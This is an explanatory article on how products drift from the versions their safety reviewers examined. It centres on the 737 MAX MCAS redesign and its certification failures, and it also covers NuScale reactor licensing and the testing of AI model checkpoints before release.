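# When a product changes after its regulator has reviewed it: the 737 MAX, NuScale and AI models

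## What does it mean for a product to drift from the version its regulator reviewed?

Design drift is the differences that build up between the version of a product that a safety reviewer examined and the version that its maker sells or releases. While certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far one flight-control function could move the aircraft's tail surface, from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees, without adequately telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, according to investigators' findings recounted in the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). NuScale, an American reactor company, raised the power of a small reactor that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already approved, then took the design through a second review. The NRC approved the 77-megawatt version, Nuclear News reported in *NRC approves NuScale uprated SMR design*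 (2025). AI developers often give outside testers a version of a model that is still in training, then release a later version that those testers never ran.

An early review is a regulator's or outside evaluator's study of a product before its design is final. The reviewed version is what the reviewer had, which may be a design, a set of documents or a saved copy of a model. The final version is the one that goes into service. A product can drift from one to the other without anyone being dishonest. Boeing and NuScale both changed a design, as manufacturers routinely do. NuScale's change went back to the reviewers, but Boeing's did not get a full review.

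### Why reviewers look early, and why products change anyway

A reviewer can influence a design while its designers are still choosing between two cooling systems, but can do little with a finished product except accept it or send it back. *A Regulatory Review Roadmap For Non-Light Water Reactors* (2017), an NRC guide for designers of reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant, says that NRC staff may sometimes give feedback while a designer is still weighing alternatives. It adds that this kind of exchange differs from the procedure many NRC staff know.

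Early review can also shorten the final review. Under staff guidance the NRC issued in 2024, a developer who completes a set list of work before applying can get a review schedule at least six months shorter than the agency's standard one. The acceptance check, in which staff decide whether an application is complete enough to review, can shrink to two weeks. The faster review depends on the applicant answering questions on time and making no substantive changes after applying. The design also must not change significantly between the early talks and the application.

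Products often drift from the version their regulator reviewed, and the review process itself is one cause. In *How it Works* (2026), a plain-language guide to aircraft certification, the FAA lists the manufacturer's duties in the test phase, which include correcting whatever does not conform and addressing anomalies found in the tests. If a regulator ordered tests and then forbade changes, it would be certifying known defects. Manufacturers also change products to reduce costs, to replace parts that suppliers have stopped making, or to meet customers' demands, as when an airline wants to carry more passengers or a utility wants more electricity from each reactor. They have plenty of time to make these changes, since an application to certify a large passenger aircraft stays valid for five years and the applicant can ask for longer. AI developers have all of these reasons to change a model,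 and training itself consists of changing it.

### Aircraft

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under its binding rules, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a manufacturer can apply with only a form, a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and "available preliminary basic data". The FAA and the manufacturer then settle which safety rules apply to the design.

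Most of the early detail comes in the certification plan, which describes what the manufacturer will build and how it will show that the design meets each rule. The plan lists the tests and analyses and gives a schedule, and manufacturers generally keep it up to date. Nearly all applicants submit one by custom. The FAA proposed in January 2024 to make the plan compulsory, but the regulations still did not require it in June 2026, and the agency's list of *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, updated in mid-September, included no final version of the proposal.

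The system safety assessment is the manufacturer's analysis of how an aircraft system can fail, how severe each failure would be and how likely it is. Here the duty is law. Since 1970 the FAA has required manufacturers of large aircraft to analyse failures on the principle that the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The usual numbers come from FAA guidance, which manufacturers may follow or replace with another acceptable method:

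- A catastrophic failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.
- A major failure, one that makes the aircraft or its crew less able to cope, may happen up to once in 100,000 hours. Some manufacturers use a draft revision that splits this band at one in ten million and calls the worse part "hazardous".
- Minor failures may happen more often.

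The classification matters for drift because changing what a function can do may change how reliable its parts must be. Suppose a function can cause at most a major failure, and its sensor fails once in a million hours, which is acceptable. If the manufacturer then gives the function enough power to bring down the aircraft, the same sensor fails a thousand times more often than the requirement allows, and the old assessment is no longer valid.

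FAA officials do not check all of this themselves. The agency lets a manufacturer's authorised employees approve items on its behalf, a practice known as delegation, which the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* page dates to the 1920s. Federal law allows the FAA to delegate but does not require it to. In practice, nearly all American makers of large aircraft use delegation. When the FAA wrote its 2024 proposal, Lockheed Martin was the only US holder of a type certificate for such aircraft without an organisation authorised to approve items for the agency.

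The law does ultimately apply to the final version. The manufacturer must show that the design complies with every applicable rule and certify that it has done so. The FAA issues the certificate only after it has examined the type design (the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft) and completed its tests. A rule listed in the eCFR as *Inspection and tests* bars anyone from altering an aircraft between the manufacturer's check that it matches those drawings and when it goes to the FAA for testing, unless the agency allows it. The rules are therefore already meant to prevent a gap between the reviewed and final versions, but they depend on the manufacturer's analysis describing the same aircraft as the drawings.

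### Reactors

Talks with the NRC before an application are voluntary. The agency's *Pre-application Process* describes an optional letter of intent, followed by several kinds of exchange. A company can submit a white paper to request feedback on a difficult or novel point, or a topical report to request a formal staff judgement on a single technical question. A later application can cite that judgement if the application stays consistent with what the staff approved. Staff can also look over a draft application to judge whether it is ready.

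A company may then seek a standard design approval, a finding by NRC staff that a reactor design, or a major part of one, meets the requirements. This step is also optional. If a licence application cites the approved design, the rule on *Finality of standard design approvals* requires the staff to rely on it, unless significant new information substantially affects the earlier finding or there is other good cause to reopen it. The rule also binds the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of independent experts. The approval does not commit the NRC to granting a licence.

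Design certification carries more weight, because the agency's commissioners grant it by issuing a rule under *Standard Design Certifications*. A company must have a licence, but it can apply for one without either.

The two long-established routes to a licence treat drift in nearly opposite ways. Under the older one, Part 50 of the regulations, the company first gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design. It finalises the design while it builds, then submits the changes to the NRC in a second application, for permission to operate. The NRC treats nothing in the first application as final unless the company asks it to. This leaves the company free to change the design, but the NRC may reject a change that has already been built. Under Part 52, the company submits everything at the start and receives one combined licence to build and operate. It faces much less risk of rejection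 at the end, but many changes during construction may need the NRC's approval. A newer route, Part 53, now has its own set of *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals* in the code.

Much of this is changing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules. In November the NRC announced a rule that concentrates the advisory committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant matters, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A rule from October bears more directly on drift because it covers evidence from another version of a company's reactor. Companies may support a commercial application with test data from demonstration reactors built under the Departments of Energy and War, but they must identify any differences in design, site or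 hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026).

### AI models

In the United States and the European Union, a developer needs no regulator's approval to release an AI model, so the steps are looser and their order varies. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and other data. During training it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. Its staff test some checkpoints for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. Outside evaluators, including government institutes and non-profit groups, may get access to a checkpoint for a limited time.

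Post-training happens next, or at the same time. These later stages of training shape how the model behaves and how well it uses its abilities. That makes post-training awkward for a reviewer, because the safety tests measure behaviour and usable ability. At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document reporting the model's safety tests.

Outside testing of AI models depends mostly on agreements between developers and evaluators, and developers began publishing system cards voluntarily. Laws have begun to cover parts of this process. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a report, including a summary of their risk assessments, when they release a new frontier model. Neither law requires an official to approve a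 model before release. AI developers therefore have no equivalent of the final check in aviation, where the FAA must approve the final version of an aircraft even if its design has drifted.

### Three gaps that "drift" can hide

When people say that a product drifted from its review, they may mean that the product changed, that nobody updated the safety analysis, or that the updated analysis never reached the person making the decision. Each of these failures can occur without the other two.

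Suppose a company makes a hospital pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at up to 100 millilitres an hour. In its safety analysis, the company considers a fault that makes the pump run at full speed, and assumes that a nurse will notice within ten minutes. By then the patient would have received about 17 millilitres, a survivable dose. A regulator's engineer reads the analysis, examines a prototype and is satisfied.

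Now the company fits a stronger motor, which raises the top speed to 300 millilitres an hour. Its engineers redo the calculation and get 50 millilitres, which is dangerous, so they add an automatic cut-off and send the whole file to the official who will sign the approval. The pump is now very different from the prototype, but the official is deciding on correct information.

The dose can also change when the pump keeps its original motor. In this case, a hospital trial finds that nurses on the night shift take thirty minutes to notice the fault, so the dose is again 50 millilitres, this time at the old speed. Nobody at the company revises the analysis, and the dose in the file is still 17 millilitres. An inspector who compared the pump with the prototype would find them identical.

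Or suppose the company does reopen the analysis after the trial. It corrects the figure to 50 millilitres and emails the new version to the engineer who examined the prototype, but that engineer has since moved to another project. The pump has not changed and the company's analysis is now right, but the official signs on the basis of the old file, which still gives the figure as 17 millilitres.

A safeguard against one of these failures can miss the others. Change control, the rules that decide which design changes a company must record, report and submit for another review, would catch the stronger motor but reveal nothing about the night nurses. Similarly, if users discover a way of prompting a released AI model that draws out an ability the developer's tests missed, the system card is out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

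In real cases, the failures tend to occur together. The investigations that the FAA summarised faulted Boeing both for inadequate disclosure and for hazard assessments that understated the danger. Even when a manufacturer keeps its analysis current, delegation allows it to submit a system safety assessment to its own authorised employees instead of to FAA staff. The manufacturer can therefore follow the procedure without the update ever reaching an FAA official who has a related decision to make.

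## How did the 737 MAX's MCAS software change before certification?

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down by moving part of its tail. Boeing first designed it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, the company extended it to low-speed flight and let it move the tail surface about four times as far, but did not redo the safety analysis. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings set off the software on two airliners, which crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

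### Why Boeing added the software

In 2011, facing a more fuel-efficient competitor from Airbus, Boeing chose to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits close to the ground. On the previous generation, the 737 NG, the engines cleared the runway by only 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. Larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that report from company records and interviews.

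Moving the engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing lifts more as this angle grows, until the airflow breaks away from it and the wing stalls. US rules require the control column to become harder to pull as the aircraft nears a stall, so that the pilot can feel it coming. When the FAA (2020) cleared the MAX to fly again, it explained that in a few situations the new engines had made the column feel lighter than the rules allow. These included approaching a stall and turning very tightly, neither of which airliners normally do.

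Boeing considered fixing the problem with small metal vanes on the wings, but found them unsatisfactory and turned to software. The software, MCAS, moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally control the nose with the elevator, a hinged flap along the stabilizer's rear edge that moves with the control column. The stabilizer itself moves more slowly and trims the aircraft, balancing it so that the pilot does not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. When MCAS turned the stabilizer to push the nose down, the pilot had to pull harder to hold the nose up, so the column felt as heavy as the rules required.

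MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The MAX had two sensors on the sides of its nose that measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched between them from flight to flight.

Investigators did not fully agree on what kind of system MCAS was. The FAA described it as a way to give the control column the right feel, while the House committee's staff put more weight on preventing a stall. The FAA had also commissioned an outside panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which included FAA staff who had not worked on the MAX and members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel could not rule out that MCAS and related functions amounted to stall protection. If they did, the panel thought, the design would not meet FAA guidance, because a single fault could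 trigger it.

### The first design and the March 2016 redesign

The first version was for a test called a wind-up turn, in which a pilot flies fast and keeps tightening the turn. The force on the aircraft rises well above 1g, the ordinary pull of gravity in level flight. MCAS acted only if the angle of attack and the g-force were both above set values, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. (The findings that the FAA recounted in 2024 put the limit at 0.55.)

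Requiring both conditions also gave some protection against a broken sensor. A false angle-of-attack reading in level flight would not have started MCAS, because the g-force would still have been near 1.

The MAX first flew in January 2016, and test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing already knew that the nose might tend to rise in this situation with the flaps up. The 737's older speed trim software, which moved the stabilizer as airspeed changed, did not make the stall behaviour acceptable. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved an expanded MCAS, which Boeing treated as part of the speed trim system. Two days later a manager described the change in an email as a remedy for a special case of stalls at high altitude with the flaps up.

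Both parts of the redesign made sense for the new task. An aircraft that slows gradually towards a stall in straight flight stays at about 1g, so MCAS would never have activated in that situation if Boeing had kept the g-force condition. The stabilizer also has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, because air flows over the tail more slowly. Boeing therefore raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds and kept smaller movements at high speeds.

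Engineers might have thought that the low-speed extension added no danger because the force on a tail surface grows roughly with the square of the speed. Since 2.5 degrees is about 4.2 times 0.6, a 2.5-degree movement should push the nose about as hard as a 0.6-degree movement at twice the speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing decided high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed extension did not require a new safety assessment. The company's last documented analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

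The comparison holds only while the aircraft stays slow. If the stabilizer forces the nose down, the aircraft dives and speeds up while the stabilizer stays where the software left it. At twice the speed, the same 2.5 degrees of deflection produces about four times as much force.

### How much the pilot's reaction time mattered

MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. At that rate, the stabilizer would reach the old limit in about 2.2 seconds and the new one in about 9.3 seconds. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds of a malfunction. The stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing expected a pilot to be able to overcome.

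| Pilot responds after | Movement under the 0.6-degree limit | Movement under the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54 degrees | 0.54 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the old limit, the software stopped within four seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond had no more to correct than one who took four. Under the new limit, the slower pilot had more than twice as much to correct. The redesign therefore made the aircraft's safety depend on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond, which had hardly mattered before.

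The four seconds came from FAA guidance for flight tests, which often allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react. The guidance sets how long test pilots wait before correcting a fault, and these pilots know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study to support the figures. It traced the three seconds to an era when crews watched their autopilots constantly, citing guidance from 1968. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected.

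Boeing had contrary evidence from its own simulator tests in 2012, in which engineers let the stabilizer run during a wind-up turn until the pilot reacted. One pilot, working with a colleague, dealt with it in about 4 seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and judged the result catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found. The test is of little use for judging the first design if, as Boeing's description suggests, the stabilizer did not stop at a limit. At MCAS's rate, it would have moved 2.7 degrees in 10 seconds, slightly more than the redesign later allowed. The test was also at high speed, where each degree has more effect. But it showed that a professional pilot could take more than twice as long to respond as Boeing assumed, even in a simulator session set up to study this failure.

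Boeing ran a separate test to show that the MAX stayed controllable when out of trim, but it used a smaller stabilizer error than MCAS could cause. The stabilizer was off by 0.6 units, the result of three seconds' movement at 0.2 degrees per second, which was the speed of the pilots' electric trim with the flaps up. Three seconds at MCAS's speed would have moved it about 0.8 units, and a full activation could move it up to 2.5.

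### Repeated activation

The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, and Boeing set no limit on the total. Pilots could move the stabilizer back with electric switches, but MCAS reset when they released them. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, the software pushed the nose down again. According to the FAA, each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, so the movements could add up.

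The pilots' switches also moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. A full MCAS activation moved it 2.5 degrees in 9.3 seconds, but the switches, at 0.2 degrees per second, took 12.5 seconds to move it back. If a pilot busy with other alarms held the switch for 5 seconds after each activation, that would undo 1 degree and leave 1.5, so after three rounds the stabilizer would be 4.5 degrees out of position. The FAA concluded that repeated commands could move the stabilizer so far that pilots could no longer counter it with the elevator alone. If each activation had been limited to 0.6 degrees, three seconds on the switch would have undone it.

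During development, Boeing considered repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because it assumed the crew would bring the aircraft back into trim each time.

During a Boeing test flight on 13 June 2016, about nine months before certification, the pilot noticed that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft in a low-speed manoeuvre. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but he accurately described the danger that a pilot who kept struggling against MCAS might gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. At a meeting on 22 June, staff agreed to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS started, which would make the manoeuvre easier to fly. They also discussed what would happen if a sensor wrongly showed a high angle. They decided that other systems would react to the failure, that MCAS's effect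 was small in comparison and that no redesign was necessary.

### The tanker version

Boeing engineers did not think of MCAS as new, partly because the company had already used it on a military aircraft, the KC-46 refuelling tanker, which is based on the 767 airliner. The tanker's version was much easier to overcome:

- It used at least two angle-of-attack sensors.
- It moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and had limited power to push the nose down.
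- Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

On the MAX, pulling back on the control column did not switch MCAS off. The crew had to recognise the problem as a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving when it should not, and carry out the procedure for it.

The tanker was a reasonable precedent for part of the first MAX design, since both used only high-speed values, but it was a poor precedent for the redesign. Boeing had extended the MAX's software to ordinary speeds without adding the two features that protected tanker crews, a second sensor and a simple way to stop the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the differences were important enough that Boeing should have presented MCAS to FAA specialists as new.

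### How Boeing classified the danger

Boeing classed it as a minor failure if MCAS did not act when needed, and allowed this to happen up to once in 1,000 hours. If MCAS acted when it was not needed, Boeing's rating depended on what the aircraft was doing.

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in ordinary flight as "major", a category that allows one failure in 100,000 flight hours. It classed the same failure in more extreme flying, such as a wind-up turn, as "hazardous", which allows one in 10 million hours. Engineers call this more extreme region the operational flight envelope, though airliners seldom enter it.

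Boeing then took credit for how seldom that happens. It assumed a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the operational envelope and multiplied this by the chance that the system would fail:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

With the credit, MCAS could meet the hazardous requirement while failing once in 10,000 hours. Without the credit, it would have had to be a thousand times more reliable. The credit even made the hazardous requirement easier to meet than the major one, which still allowed only one failure in 100,000 hours.

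The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that Boeing had misused the number, which came from FAA guidance. In the panel's view, that guidance was meant for choosing which handling tests to fly, not for calculating whether a system was reliable enough.

Even if the guidance had allowed the calculation, the redesign weakened the case for it. In the first version, MCAS acted only when the g-force was high, so a broken sensor could do harm only during an unusual manoeuvre. It was at least logical to multiply the probability of the sensor failing by the probability of such a manoeuvre. After March 2016, a broken sensor could set off MCAS in level flight whenever a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, as is often the case shortly after takeoff. If a failure that happens once in 10,000 hours can have hazardous effects in those conditions, the aircraft misses the requirement by a factor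 of a thousand.

Boeing could fairly answer that it had claimed the credit only for extreme flying and had assessed ordinary flight separately, as "major". The case for the redesign then depends on whether that classification was right, which required pilots to react within about 4 seconds and fully trim the aircraft after each activation. Boeing did not test those assumptions against the new design, though tests could have shown that the classification was wrong. Because it had chosen the lower class, it did not try the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in a simulator or examine repeated activations, according to AirlineRatings, a trade publication reporting on the Lion Air investigation.

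Boeing's analysis of sensor failures also missed that MCAS had made a single false reading more dangerous. It covered only the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already rated that combination as catastrophic, the most severe rating, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But a single false reading was enough to trigger MCAS, and it is far more common than a double failure. If each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, for example, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which makes a single failure 100,000 times more likely.

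A higher classification might have forced Boeing to change the design. Boeing's *stablizer trim system* (2022), a safety analysis that the FAA released with the technical description redacted, sets out the American and European rules. Under the European rule, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single fault. If Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic, it could not have met that rule with one sensor, however reliable. The American rule on flight controls requires that an aircraft can keep flying and land safely after any single failure, without exceptional pilot skill or strength. Boeing concluded that the MAX's stabilizer system met this requirement.

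### What the larger limit did in the two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, with 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the plane's angle-of-attack sensors, and neither the shop nor the airline's mechanics had caught the error. The sensor's readings were too high, which made the airspeed and altitude displays wrong and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The high readings also activated MCAS once the crew retracted the flaps.

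MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, tried to recreate the conditions in a simulator. After two activations that the pilot did not counter, the control column became "too heavy" to move, according to the House committee's summary of KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Two full activations move the stabilizer 5 degrees, more than eight times what the original design allowed in one activation.

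MCAS had also activated on the same aircraft the day before, but a different crew landed it safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board compared the two Lion Air flights with the Ethiopian one described below. It found that the three crews had reacted differently, and that none had reacted as Boeing assumed. Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms that a faulty sensor could set off at once.

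Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, with 157 people on board. A false angle-of-attack reading again triggered MCAS, which activated four times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The investigation was still open, so the committee relied on press coverage and Ethiopia's interim report. Under the original limit, four activations could have moved the stabilizer by at most 2.4 degrees in total, less than the redesigned software could move it in a single activation.

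The smaller limit might not have saved the Lion Air flight, since 20 activations of 0.6 degrees add up to 12 degrees if the crew does not counter them with trim. Keeping the g-force condition that Boeing removed would probably have mattered more. Both aircraft were climbing away from an airport, when the g-force is normally close to 1, so the first version of MCAS would most likely have stayed off.

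The FAA required changes to each of these features before the MAX could fly again. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it must stop while the pilot still has enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.

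## Why did the MCAS change not reach the officials judging it?

Boeing told some FAA staff that it had extended MCAS to low-speed flight, but it left the change out of documents that the agency's safety engineers relied on. The officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not hear of it either. The FAA's test pilots knew, but the other two groups did not learn of it from them. When the main safety assessments arrived a few months before certification, the FAA handed their approval back to Boeing.

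### What Boeing called the software

At a briefing in May 2012, Boeing showed FAA staff 482 slides about the new aircraft, which included two lines about MCAS. Boeing presented MCAS as a minor modification to an existing system and said it worked only at higher speeds, which was true at the time. Insurance Journal (2020) took its account of the briefing from a timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the Office of Inspector General that audits the FAA.

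A year later Boeing staff discussed how to describe the software, and they worried mainly about training. The FAA sets five levels of training, A to E, for pilots who move between related aircraft. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer without using a simulator. On 4 May 2013 the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues. One was the risk that training would exceed Level B, partly because adding MCAS had forced a change to the autopilot.

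According to an entry of 21 May in Boeing's tracking database, "every new buzzword" cost the company and its customers money, because someone had to change the manuals and the training. The entry suggested dropping the name MCAS and calling the function "revised speed trim". An email of 7 June shows that the staff decided, as a compromise, to keep the name inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the older Speed Trim software. If they stressed that it was new, according to the email, there might be "greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's authorised representatives, an employee who approves items on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the plan.

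The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published these records, accepted that the description was technically accurate because MCAS was part of the speed trim system. No senior Boeing official attended the meeting. Boeing later pointed out that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, and that its staff had identified the system to the FAA by name and called it new. Both points are fair, but they omit the other half of the plan, which was to describe the system in a way that would create less work.

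The FAA relies on manufacturers to identify important differences from earlier models, according to a 2021 inspector general's report quoted by The Columbian. Boeing had not identified MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. The FAA and manufacturers settle new or disputed points about a design in formal documents called issue papers. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 of them for the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

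The speed trim label also affected the cockpit's warning lights. In November 2012 Boeing sketched a light to show that MCAS had failed. Its chief engineer later testified that Boeing dropped the idea because the existing light for a speed trim failure would be enough.

In 2013 the label covered software that could move the stabilizer 0.6 degrees in an unusual high-speed turn. Boeing kept using the label after changing the software so that it could move the stabilizer four times as far.

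### The morning of 30 March 2016

Boeing's leaders approved the redesign at a meeting that began at eight in the morning. At 11:16 the same morning Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, emailed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle, the office that judges what training pilots need. He asked permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. Boeing argued that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the design its managers had just replaced. The FAA official did not know about the redesign and agreed to the removal.

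The House committee could not determine whether Forkner knew what the meeting had approved, though the timing looks suspicious. Boeing had been trying to limit the training since 2013, so he had a reason to send that email at any point in the programme. On 17 January 2017, more than nine months after the redesign, he raised the subject again, asking the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables that list the differences between the MAX and its predecessor.

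Boeing did plan to show the new software to FAA test pilots. The slides for the 30 March meeting included an "FAA Communication Plan", under which Boeing and FAA pilots would try the software in an engineering simulator around 13 June and fly it around 11 July. The pilots would feel how the aircraft handled near a stall, the problem the redesign was meant to solve, but someone else at the FAA would judge what happened if the software acted on a false sensor reading.

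### The safety assessments

Two certification plans covered most of the work on MCAS, one for the stabilizer and one for the autoflight system, whose computer ran the MCAS software. The FAA at first meant to check the important parts itself. In April 2015 it let Boeing approve several documents under the stabilizer plan, but it kept approval of the safety assessments for both systems.

The FAA later gave up approval of both the stabilizer and autoflight assessments. Boeing submitted the stabilizer assessment in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing's authorised staff. In January 2017 the FAA rejected the autoflight assessment because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft on 8 March. The House committee took this sequence from US accident investigators,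 and added that the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans by November 2016.

An FAA engineer found mistakes in the autoflight assessment. The agency then let Boeing's own staff decide whether Boeing had fixed them.

The assessments came late, but FAA managers told the inspector general that manufacturers often complete them towards the end of certification, according to the aviation news service AIN (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that even the preliminary hazard information arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design of MCAS. Boeing sent only a summary of it, at about the point when the FAA authorises its own inspections and test flights. The detailed analysis and important assumptions stayed in internal documents that Boeing calls coordination sheets.

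Those internal sheets followed the design, while the documents that went to the FAA did not.

| Date | Document | Intended reader | What it gave as the MCAS limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Coordination sheet, revision B | Boeing engineers | 0.6 degrees |
| 30 March 2016 | Coordination sheet, revision D | Boeing engineers | 2.5 degrees |
| 30 March 2016 | Request to cut MCAS from the pilot manual | FAA training official | Described as acting far outside normal flight |
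| Not updated after the redesign | Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | FAA engineers | No account of the low-speed extension |
| November 2016 | Stabilizer safety assessment | FAA, then Boeing's authorised staff | Probably 0.6 degrees |
| January 2017 | Autoflight safety assessment | FAA, then Boeing's authorised staff | Unclear, with no documented analysis of the low-speed values |

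The FAA has released Boeing's stabilizer analysis only with the technical description redacted, so readers can't confirm which figure it used, but other evidence suggests it was the old one. The last analysis of MCAS that the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find covered only the high-speed version. The Seattle Times also reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA stated a limit of 0.6 degrees, and that FAA engineers had believed this was the limit.

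Teal told congressional staff that someone would have had to update the certification plans after a change to MCAS, but nobody did. This was an ordinary failure, though possibly the most important one in the sequence, because an FAA engineer would expect to learn from the plans that MCAS had changed.

### Who knew inside the FAA

FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign by the summer of 2016 because they were flying it, and Boeing had mentioned it in briefings to various FAA staff. But the certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training told the inspector general that "they were unaware of the revision to MCAS", in a passage quoted by Courthouse News.

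The division of labour made it easy for news of the change to miss the people who needed it. Test pilots judge how an aircraft handles, certification engineers judge what happens when parts of it fail, and the Aircraft Evaluation Group looks at how airline crews will operate it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that pilots working on certification and pilots working on airline operations may know too little about each other's field. A test pilot who found that the new software improved the stall would have had no obvious reason to contact the Evaluation Group, especially if nobody had told him that the group had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual.

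Boeing also spread its description of MCAS across several certification documents, because the MAX was legally a modified 737 and many of its documents were revisions of those for the previous model. The panel concluded that an FAA engineer who read the submissions would not have learned which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. After the first crash, the FAA's own reviewers wrote in a draft that an independent reviewer could not have assessed the safety document effectively on its own, or understood from it how MCAS linked with other systems.

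The FAA had few people to piece the information together. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, who covered the 747, 767, 777 and 787 as well as the 737. The Boeing organisation that approved items on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people. The panel complained that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing was checking it properly. It did not object to delegation itself.

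Boeing's authorised representatives could in theory have told the FAA about the MCAS change, since they worked inside the company and owed a duty to the FAA. In December 2015, one of them asked colleagues whether a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could mislead MCAS. The House committee found that neither this person nor Boeing passed the concern to the FAA, and that no rule specifically required them to. Boeing's procedures also discouraged it. Representatives had to try to settle questions within Boeing first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only on narrow technical points, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation.

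The FAA conceded, in comments on the inspector general's 2020 timeline, that poor communication with Boeing and within the agency had left it with an incomplete understanding of the change, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The follow-up audit by the Department of Transportation OIG (2021) found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the audit's recommendations, two of which are still listed as open. One of those two would require the Aircraft Evaluation Group to formally document its approvals, such as the one it gave Forkner by email.

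### Boeing's and the FAA's defences

Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that the final design of MCAS differed from the earlier one and now covered low-speed flight. It added that FAA staff had seen the expanded software operate during certification flights. In a September 2020 letter, it said this showed it had not hidden MCAS from the FAA or its customers.

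Much of Boeing's answer is true, and the inspector general's findings about the flight-test staff support it. Boeing did not keep the change from the whole FAA. But its answer addresses only whether it mentioned the change, and the FAA's engineers needed more than a mention. In the reply that the House committee quotes, Boeing refers to changed "parameters" and a wider operating range. It does not claim to have told the engineers reviewing the safety assessment that the stabilizer limit had gone from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It also does not explain why, if it was telling people freely, it did not correct the certification plans.

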